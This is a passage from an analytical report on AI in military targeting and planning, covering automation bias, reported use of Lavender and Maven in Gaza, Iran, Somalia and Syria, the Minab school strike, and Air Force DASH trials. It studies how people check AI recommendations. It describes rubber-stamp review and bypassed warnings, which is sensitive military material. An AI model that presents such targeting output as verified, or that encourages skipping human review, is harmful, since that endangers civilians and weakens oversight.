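| 10% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 4% | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| 1% | 10 | 80% | 8 |

The first improvement cuts the software's mistakes by more than half but makes the outcome slightly worse. The second makes the outcome much better, even though people miss four out of five of the remaining mistakes. A headquarters that counts only the software's mistakes would see both as progress.

As software improves, the obvious mistakes usually disappear first. Seeing a haystack labelled "tank" reminds an analyst to stay alert, but a plausible label on the wrong kind of lorry gives no such reminder. How well an analyst caught errors in an old version may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will catch them in the new one.

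### Answering before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before the machine gives its own. Everybody in the West Point study did this, so the study can't show whether it helped. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms without this step, alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced got about 80 percent right when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. Wrong advice affected these professionals, who were doing their own job, far more than it affected the cadets. But classifying a mammogram is harder than telling two kinds of aircraft apart, so the order of the steps can't explain the whole difference.

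In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of presenting AI suggestions to 199 online volunteers who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than displaying a suggestion with an explanation did, but they didn't eliminate it. People also liked them less, which is a practical problem in a headquarters where users can ask the developers to remove a screen they dislike.

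Another drawback of answering first is that people may defend an answer once they have given it. The method suits an analyst who can judge the picture unaided, but it is much less useful to a planner who faces 200 possible combinations of aircraft and tankers and has no first answer to give.

### Information without a recommendation

Software can also organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this on doctors and other medical staff treating simulated trauma patients. Each person worked through three cases without AI, three with information that the system had organised, and six with the same kind of information plus recommendations on blood transfusion and brain surgery. The researchers deliberately made three of these 12 recommendations wrong. They chose borderline cases so that the mistakes would look realistic, and kept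 most of the advice correct so that people wouldn't stop trusting it.

Participants made correct decisions more often when AI gave them information and recommendations than when they had no AI. A headquarters that hid every recommendation to prevent automation bias might therefore lose this benefit. The experiment's design would also suit military tests better than one with an adviser that is right half the time, because it lets researchers measure in the same session how much people gain from good advice and lose from bad advice.

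### Explanations and accuracy figures

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but their results are the hardest to interpret. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. A reader's comment under Schneier's post describes the explanation as three points of source data. If so, participants could weigh the data for themselves, which is more useful than reading a sentence about how the algorithm works.

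But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. CSET warns that language models can make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. In the earlier clinic example, "three records agree" would have been accurate but misleading, and a useful explanation would have been that all three came from one informant.

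The cadets' response suggests that officers will use accuracy information if they get it, but its value also depends on how specific it is. A general statement that a system is well tested gives them no reason to treat one recommendation differently from the next. An analyst who knows that the system is right 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow, knows when to look harder. Even if those percentages are correct, the analyst still has to find out whether a particular object is a tank.

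### Forced checks and second opinions

Romeo and Conti's review found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A screen could, for instance, require an officer to open the original image and enter the date of the last observation before the approval button works. This takes time on every target, including the easy ones, and people can learn to click through it without verifying anything, especially if the required field accepts an answer like "checked".

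How well people judge machine advice also seems to depend on what they are held accountable for. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that volunteers made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. An officer whose superior asks only how many targets were processed has no such incentive.

In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews sharing the same automated displays were just as likely as volunteers working alone to miss events the system failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Warning people specifically about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but did not change how often they missed unannounced events. A second officer is more likely to help by starting from different evidence, as the colleague who found the clinic did.

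## Evidence from Gaza, Iran, Somalia and Syria

In a war, outsiders usually learn how carefully personnel checked a target only when an officer talks to a journalist or a strike goes badly wrong, so the known cases are a poor sample of ordinary shifts.

The evidence comes from official statements, named witnesses, anonymous insiders and outside analysts. Officials have access to the records and choose what to release. Survivors can describe what a missile did, but not what the staff saw on their screens. Anonymous officers may have seen those screens, but readers can't judge their motives. Analysts who count strikes and deaths rarely know which strikes involved AI.

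### Gaza: the 20-second check

The most detailed testimony about hurried checks concerns the Israeli software Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected fighters.

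One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have few if any women in combat roles, and the sound of the person's voice was often enough to tell. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

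A check like this can catch a phone that a fighter's wife now uses, but not a man who shares a fighter's name or bought a fighter's old phone. The officers said that Lavender also marked police and civil-defence workers whose communications resembled those of fighters, and most of these workers would pass the check too.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, an error rate of about 10 percent. The army then approved wide use of the list. A random sample is the right method, but if it contained 300 names, the true error rate could have been from about 7 to 14 percent. The staff also tested only for affiliation, so they could have counted a Hamas office worker with no military role, whom the law protects, as a correct result.

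The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The military may have required this examination even if, as reported, some officers spent only 20 seconds on it. But its denial contradicts the report that Lavender scores people by their likely membership in a militant group.

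The six interviews are good evidence that some officers checked names this way, but they give little indication of how many did. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) makes a slightly broader claim, citing reports that operators often treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision.

Commanders' choice of the minimum score for targeting a person probably mattered more than any officer's haste. The officers said that this threshold changed, and that lowering it made targets of more police and civil-defence workers. The next table uses invented figures and assumes that a hurried check catches 5 percent of the errors and a careful one catches 60 percent.

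| Minimum score | People marked | Wrongly marked | Errors left after a hurried check | Errors left after a careful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 500 | 475 | 200 |
| Low | 25,000 | 4,250 | about 4,040 | 1,700 |

With these figures, careful officers using the low bar let through more than three times as many errors as hurried officers using the high one.

Later reporting also shifted attention from individual officers to the limits their commanders set. In December 2024 the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, described an order from 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Officers could comply with that order whether they spent 20 seconds or an hour on the file.

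The best-known figure for Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets, comes from Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023. He said in an interview that staff used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that in the 2021 war the software produced 100 a day, half of which Israel attacked. This is decent evidence of output, but it doesn't show that people rejected the other half as wrong, because the war lasted 11 days and may have ended before anyone got to them.

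### Iran: one target every 86 seconds

The American figures from the war with Iran come mostly from officials, but they also measure output. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, cites the two most common figures in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, and Central Command's fact sheet lists more than 13,000 in 38 days.

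According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn court declaration in June 2026 that a government version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

| Period | Targets | Average per day | One target every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 | 173 seconds |
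| 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | 253 seconds |

Many people work at once, so the last column does not show how much time staff had for each target. If 100 people each spent 12 hours reviewing the first day's targets, they had an average of 72 minutes for each one. Ten people would have had about seven minutes.

Much of the work of preparing targets may also have been done long before the war. A military that has planned for years to fight Iran already has files on bases and factories, so the first day's rate mainly measures how fast ships and aircraft could fire. Sources also disagree on what the figure of 1,000 refers to. Brennan writes that US forces struck these targets, Just Security writes that they selected them, and NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options.

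The figures are more useful for estimating how many people careful checking would have required. The second officer in the clinic example needed 90 minutes to check one target. At that rate, 1,000 targets would take 1,500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 125 people. If the files were otherwise sound and each needed only ten minutes with a recent image, 14 people could have checked them all in one shift. Neither number is excessive for a headquarters fighting a major war, so the pace alone didn't rule out a fresh look at each target.

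Officials have described what the software did only in general terms. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) says AI tools helped staff synthesise intelligence and build strike packages, the combinations of forces for an attack. The court declaration is the strongest evidence because lying in one is a crime, but "contributing" could mean anything from summarising a weather report to ranking the targets.

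### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. An analysis in Just Security describes three strikes on the compound between about 10:00 and 10:45, during lessons. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to an interior prayer room and called their parents. The second strike hit that room. Missile fragments were consistent with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US Navy ships fire, and a video showed a Tomahawk hitting the Iranian naval facility next door that day.

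The death counts differ. An NPR report on Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths, Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) put the number of children killed at about 120.

Almost everything the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials. One told NPR in March that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault. Two told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might be the cause.

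The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. According to Los Angeles Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry, which still described a naval facility. These accounts are consistent, but reporters rarely disclose enough to show whether different newspapers spoke to different people.

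In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, a July report for CNN, Cohen writes that critical databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Common Dreams repeated the story, but both relied on CNN's three sources, so they don't corroborate it.

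If CNN's sources are right, this was almost the reverse of automation bias, because the system marked the information as unreliable and people used it anyway. How bad that decision was depends partly on how common the warnings were. Ignoring the warning was astonishing if only the school's file carried one. But if 600 of the first 1,000 files did, commanders couldn't have heeded them all without more staff or far fewer strikes on the first day. That would make the decision easier to understand but no easier to defend, since they could have ordered the re-checks before the war.

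AI's role in the strike is much less clear. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays the allegation that Maven adopted the wrong classification from the database. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blame over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

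Palantir's denial and heise's allegation can both be true. Maven may have accurately displayed an old human error in the database, in which case the software worked as designed. The same entry could have misled staff working from spreadsheets, as an old address did before the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999. AI might still have contributed by making such a large first day of strikes possible and making commanders less willing to stop and recheck. This is plausible because the sources describe a rush, although commanders also rush without AI.

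Even a supplier may not know what its model did. Brennan writes that Anthropic's Claude provided an extra reasoning layer within Maven. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

Newsweek reported on 26 November that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings, nine months after the strike. Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. In the usual third stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts review all the imagery and other intelligence. CNN found that nobody had ordered this third stage by early July. One US official said that an independent investigation was meant to replace it.

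A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and reportedly submitted a first report in April. Central Command then held on to the report. The official told CNN that it needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. During the delay, CNN's sources said, only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved, although commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

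### The hearing of 16 September

What happened in Minab was still unexplained when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that examines human rights but doesn't write laws, held its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

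*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a hearing where witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The witnesses gave expert opinions, not first-hand accounts from a targeting cell. None of them represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to establish how long anyone had spent on a target in Iran. Some of the concern is much older than the war. Human Rights Watch has worked on human control over the use of force for more than a decade, according to *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), its briefing for UN talks in June.

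The witnesses' warning is still a fair one. At Minab, commanders had approved the target, and that didn't protect the school.

A bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs would require more than approval: commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This rule might not have saved the school either, because the wrong entry in the target database was a non-AI source. An officer who compared Maven's display with that entry would have found that the two agreed. The rule would work better if it also required recent evidence.

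### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether AI makes attacks more or less dangerous for civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at a longer period for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Project Maven's image recognition reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's reporting. The analysis compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

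| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 are due to more deaths per strike.

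The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. Even if the underlying risk hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap of this size roughly one time in four.

The rules also changed shortly before the software arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Bot Mutiny lists two more changes, also acknowledged in the new analysis: lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more extensively. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths even without the software.

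The timing of the increase is also evidence against attributing it to Maven alone. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the rest of 2017 after Trump's declaration and 47 in 2018, according to *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019). That is about 3.8 and 3.9 a month, so the pace barely changed in Maven's first full year. It jumped to 12 a month in early 2019. The software might have helped by then, but US Africa Command gave another reason in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019), saying that Somali forces had become more capable and were gathering information that led to more targets.

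Part of the "after" period may also have involved very little AI, because the first analysts to try the software in Somalia soon gave up on it. Manson reports that the early models correctly detected fewer than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes fewer than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

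Official casualty figures are inconclusive. In March 2019, Africa Command said none of its air strikes in Somalia had killed or injured a civilian, according to The Washington Times (2019), and the Pentagon accused the Somali armed group al-Shabaab of inventing reports. About two weeks later, the command admitted that a 2018 strike had killed two civilians. Experts told The Intercept that looser targeting standards could also lead the military to count more civilians as combatants.

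The Intercept published the same analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The headline is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI caused the rise, which the data can't show. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, is sound. To determine whether AI affected civilian harm, an analyst would need to know which strikes used the software, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

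### A vehicle near Barisha

Reporting does link one strike in Syria to a particular detection. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, writes that while most of the surveillance was on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

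A farm labourer named Barakat was about 300 metres from the compound, on his way home from an olive press with two friends. He later told NPR that helicopters hit their vehicle. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand, and the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

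Barakat, a named witness, can describe the attack but not the detection. Manson's account covers the detection but not what the men were doing on the road. Shabibi links the two accounts, and the place and time fit, but no public evidence proves that the vehicle Maven detected was Barakat's.

If the software was used, it correctly marked a vehicle. The mistake came next, when somebody had to decide whether the people inside were a threat. Better detection can mean that a commander has to judge more civilians, with only moments to do it. It can also reveal civilians in time to hold fire, so its effect depends heavily on what the commander can find out after a detection.

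No public record shows what the ground commander knew. Someone may have studied the vehicle's route for several minutes, or may have seen only a marked object moving along a road during a dangerous raid.

### The case for speed and precision

Military leaders argue that AI lets them fight faster and protects people. According to Brennan, Admiral Cooper said that AI had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that the US achieved its objectives in Iran in less than 40 days. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told Bloomberg that the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators the US had to stay ahead in AI and named targeting cycles among its uses.

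The argument for speed is strongest for targets that move. If a launcher fires and drives away within ten minutes, a process that takes hours will never catch it, and the next missile may kill somebody. Aircrews benefit from faster warnings for the same reason. Buildings don't move, but attackers may still want to hit many at once, before the enemy empties them or moves its air defences. That is a good reason to hurry on the first day of a war, but it doesn't justify leaving a seven-year-old image in the target file the week before.

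Cooper's 40 days are weaker evidence because Israel was fighting alongside the US and the campaign can't be rerun without Maven for comparison. A faster war may harm fewer civilians if it ends sooner, or more if it includes more strikes.

Claims about precision need more care because the word can mean either that a weapon hit the point its crew aimed at or that this point was the right place to strike. At Minab, the missiles appear to have struck the compound that planners selected, so better guidance would not have changed the outcome. According to Bot Mutiny, a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The statement included no error rate or comparison with strikes planned without Maven.

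Minab was one strike among 13,000, and it doesn't show whether the overall error rate was high or low. A wrong strike on an empty warehouse doesn't become an international scandal, so counting known disasters doesn't reveal how many mistakes were made. An error rate of 1 percent would mean 130 wrong targets. A reliable figure would require investigating strikes afterward, and Just Security notes that the Trump administration has considerably cut the resources for this work.

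### Records that would show whether people checked

Central Command, the Israeli military and other users of these systems could answer many of these questions from their own records, provided the systems keep them:

- Review time and sources opened. A log of these can't show that an officer read anything, and people who know about it may leave files open while they do something else.
- Rejections, with reasons. If the software gets worse in snow, careful reviewers should reject more of its output when it snows. A rejection rate that stays flat while accuracy drops is a bad sign.
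- The date of the last observation. The system should store it separately from the date of the last edit.
- Warnings and overrides. Each entry should name the warning, the person who bypassed it and the reason that person gave. At Minab this could show whether commanders saw a warning about that particular site.
- Changes to limits. If a commander lowers the minimum score or raises the permitted number of civilian deaths, the log should include the time and the commander's name. In Gaza this would help separate the effect of hasty officers from that of the rules they worked under.
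- The software's part in each strike. Investigators need to know whether a tool detected the object, recommended the target or only drafted the order, and which version did it. With that information, Airwars could have compared strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't.
- Findings after the strike. Staff should attach them to the original file, including any correction to the database, so that a reviewer can see which checks missed the mistake.

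Armed forces have good reasons to keep individual files secret, since the files can reveal informants and surveillance methods. Totals are much less sensitive. Without naming any site, Central Command could publish how many of the first day's targets had a confirmed observation from the previous month and how many were struck despite a warning.

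## Choosing among plans that software generates

Planners used to write by hand two or three courses of action for attacking a validated target, compare them and brief the commander on the best one. Software can now draft hundreds within minutes, so planners spend more of their time describing the problem beforehand, and comparing and fixing the drafts afterwards.

### Setting the problem

Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy lorries from crossing a river for 48 hours. A planner who uses software has to start by specifying the goal, the forces available, what those forces may not do, and whether speed matters more than saving ammunition. When planners write the plan by hand, they discover many of these constraints along the way, often because a colleague objects.

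The typical error in these plans is an omitted constraint. If friendly troops need a bridge on Saturday and nobody enters that fact, perhaps because everyone in the room already knows it, the software may recommend destroying the bridge. Major General Robert Claude described a case from a 2025 Air Force trial, which The War Zone reported in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software proposed infrared (heat-seeking) weapons without allowing for cloudy weather.

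Planners can catch some omissions by reading the first few drafts, adding whatever is missing and running the software again. This works well for a destroyed bridge, which somebody will notice, but less well for an infrared seeker under cloud, because the plan looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the weapon. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) similarly reports that the trial's errors were subtle and so took more expertise to correct.

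### Comparing options

A long list of options may contain very few ideas. Five types of aircraft, four weapons, five routes and three take-off times give 300 combinations, and all 300 might bomb the same bridge. Blocking the road on the far bank or attacking the fuel depot that supplies the lorries would each be a different plan. US Army doctrine already expects courses of action to be distinguishable from one another, but a planner who sees 300 rows on a screen can easily assume that the software has covered everything.

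It helps to group the options first by what they would do to the enemy and then by what they depend on. If every option needs the same tanker aircraft, a breakdown leaves the commander with no alternative.

Software can also suggest options that planners wouldn't have considered. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in the same trial, told DefenseScoop that he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs a sensor, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). He added that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. His limited training makes such suggestions valuable, but it also makes him less able to check them, since he may not know when a satellite is the wrong choice.

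Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wants to keep the software's tasks narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that this lets people keep a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like. But narrow tasks also produce fewer useful surprises.

### Repairing a draft

A plan can look sensible in every detail and still be impossible to carry out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a target that requires four long-range missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available jets, each able to carry two of the missiles. But only pilots with a particular qualification may use this missile, and the squadron keeps that information in its own files. Unless someone calls the squadron to check the pilots' qualifications, the plan may fail.

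The planner then has to repair the plan, and one change usually forces others. If the nearest qualified pilots are at a base 600 kilometres further away, their jets arrive 45 minutes later at 800 kilometres an hour. They may need extra fuel, and the escorts may already have left. Software is good at working through these knock-on changes, but the planner should check the whole revised plan, because switching pilots can leave the jets short of fuel.

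Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in a later trial, called some of the software's drafts "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Whether such a draft saves time depends on what is missing. Adding a callsign takes seconds, but if the plan needs another tanker, planners could have to start again.

### DASH 1 and DASH 2

The best public evidence on this work comes from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of trials in Las Vegas. In each trial, software teams spend about two weeks building tools alongside air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets.

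Software sped up decisions seven-fold in the first DASH experiment, in spring 2025, according to Air Force figures in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. ExecutiveGov reports that the battle managers first fought a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software, so some of the gain may come from practice. Letting half the crews start with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice.

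DASH 2, in July 2025, concentrated on choosing the best weapon system for a known target. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Officials have given very different figures for the speed-up:

- Claude said people took about 16 minutes to produce three options and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. That is 120 times faster for the set.
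- Breaking Defense divided the same times by the number of options and got 400 times faster per option.
- Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster.

The last figure is the most conservative, but Ohlund didn't explain what it includes. None of the three figures measures how long it took to reach a decision that a commander could safely act on.

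Accounts of the options' quality also seem to conflict. Claude said the options "weren't necessarily completely viable", while the Department of War said the software was on par with humans in accuracy. Both can be true if the humans also made many mistakes. One vendor's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and Ohlund said that a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. That is encouraging, because no single correction can fix the habits of a whole staff. But the higher figure is an estimate of what would have happened, and at 90 percent, 600 of 6,000 options would still be invalid.

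### Six thousand options at ten seconds each

One person cannot review 6,000 options in the hour the software takes to produce them. At ten seconds each, the review would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, so finishing it in an hour would require 17 people. Ten seconds is also too short to check fuel, weather and crews. The next table shows the reviewing time for 20 problems with 300 options each.

| Options reviewed for each problem | At 10 seconds each | At 2 minutes each |
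|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 16.7 hours | 200 hours |
| The top 10 | 33 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| The top 3 | 10 minutes | 2 hours |

In practice, people depend on the software's ranking. In DASH 2, the tools ranked their own recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. A battle manager who reads only the top three of 300 recommendations relies on the software's judgment that the other 297 are worse.

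Ranking can make the effect of an omitted constraint much worse. Suppose infrared-guided weapons can reach a target in 20 minutes and satellite-guided ones need 35. Software that ranks by speed and doesn't account for clouds will put the infrared options first. If clouds block infrared guidance, all of the top ten may be useless even if 70 percent of the full list is valid. Plans that ignore a constraint often look faster or cheaper than plans that respect it, so invalid plans tend to rank higher. The validity rate for the whole list is therefore a poor guide to the validity of the options a commander will see, and the published DASH 2 figures don't report the two rates separately.

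A headquarters can reduce this risk by using ordinary rule-based software, before the ranking starts, to reject any plan that breaks a known limit on weather, fuel or crew hours. Planners can also open a few lower-ranked options. If the 40th option looks better than the first, the ranking is probably based on the wrong criteria.

### DASH 3: 97 percent against 48

In DASH 3, in September 2025, operators from the US, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and one Air Force team. In the Air Force's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best system were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard.

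The problems were broader than in DASH 2. They ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*.

The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. It has the expertise to do so, but it also ran the trial and hopes to use the results to buy software. Neither account defines "viable" or reports how many plans the evaluators judged or whether they knew which ones came from people. If they knew, an evaluator who expected the software to do well may have judged a neat machine-written plan more leniently. Removing the labels and putting every plan in the same format would have been a simple precaution.

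The comparison also sets the best of several systems against typical human work. Picking the best system after seeing the scores tends to overstate how good it is. If seven tools were equally good, each producing a viable plan 80 percent of the time, and evaluators judged 30 plans from each, the top scorer would still average almost 90 percent. Luck can't plausibly explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent. But a headquarters deciding what to expect from these tools needs the scores of the other six, and it would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew.

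Ohlund told Breaking Defense about other reasons for the gap. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing, including about 20 pages of documents, and people forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Part of the 97 percent is therefore due to the developers' data preparation, which somebody would have to repeat in a war whenever the data changed.

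A score of 48 percent suggests that this wasn't normal work, since a commander wouldn't keep a staff whose plans failed half the time. The trial is good evidence that software with clean data can beat stressed people on problems they haven't trained for, but much weaker evidence that it would beat an experienced crew doing its usual job. The result is still relevant, because a real war may also involve unfamiliar problems and tired people.

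The most important omission was weather, which caused the best-known mistake in DASH 2. The simulation couldn't fully include it, so people added weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons away from clouds.

Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. He also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

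### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several of these steps in a trial called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes three tools working in sequence. One recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could do it, and the third added the supporting forces. Different companies built the tools, and Air Force software passed the data between them.

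Linking tools is much closer to real staff work, but it lets errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time, their errors are unrelated and nobody catches any, the final plan is right only 73 percent of the time. At 97 percent each, it is right 91 percent of the time. A planner who sees only the final plan may also struggle to tell which tool went wrong. A short check after each step would help, but it would slow planning somewhat.

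The main result from MASH is a statement by one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. That is about eight to 12 minutes each, a large gain, although the team had also had a week's practice. The operators served as "expert evaluators" while developers sat behind them and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but the operators were evaluating software they had helped to shape.

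In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that data analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous successes. He gave no viability figure.

Another DASH followed in July. Henley's article for the U.S. Air Force, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, says the tasks were recommending actions against targets and generating courses of action. It also reports that a Space Force officer led the crew and that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. That change tests whether the software still shows a plan that was acceptable only under the old rules, which DASH 3's headline figures don't measure.

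The official account of the July trial contains no speed or viability figures. Viability may have become harder to score. Ohlund said the trials were moving to ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer and require people to weigh trade-offs. Two competent officers can disagree about whether a plan for such a problem is viable, so a viability percentage would need to come with a measure of how often the judges agreed.

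### Seventy-two hours of air planning

The DASH tools handle small parts of a process that takes an air headquarters three days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined each stage of that process to see where software could help. Their study is a projection, because the system they propose doesn't exist. The hours below count back from the start of the day's missions.

| Stage | Hours before | What software could do | What planners would review or decide |
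|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72–60 | Outside the study | The aims of the air campaign |
| Target list | 60–36 | Combine intelligence, keep one current list, produce slides | Which targets belong on the list, and in what order |
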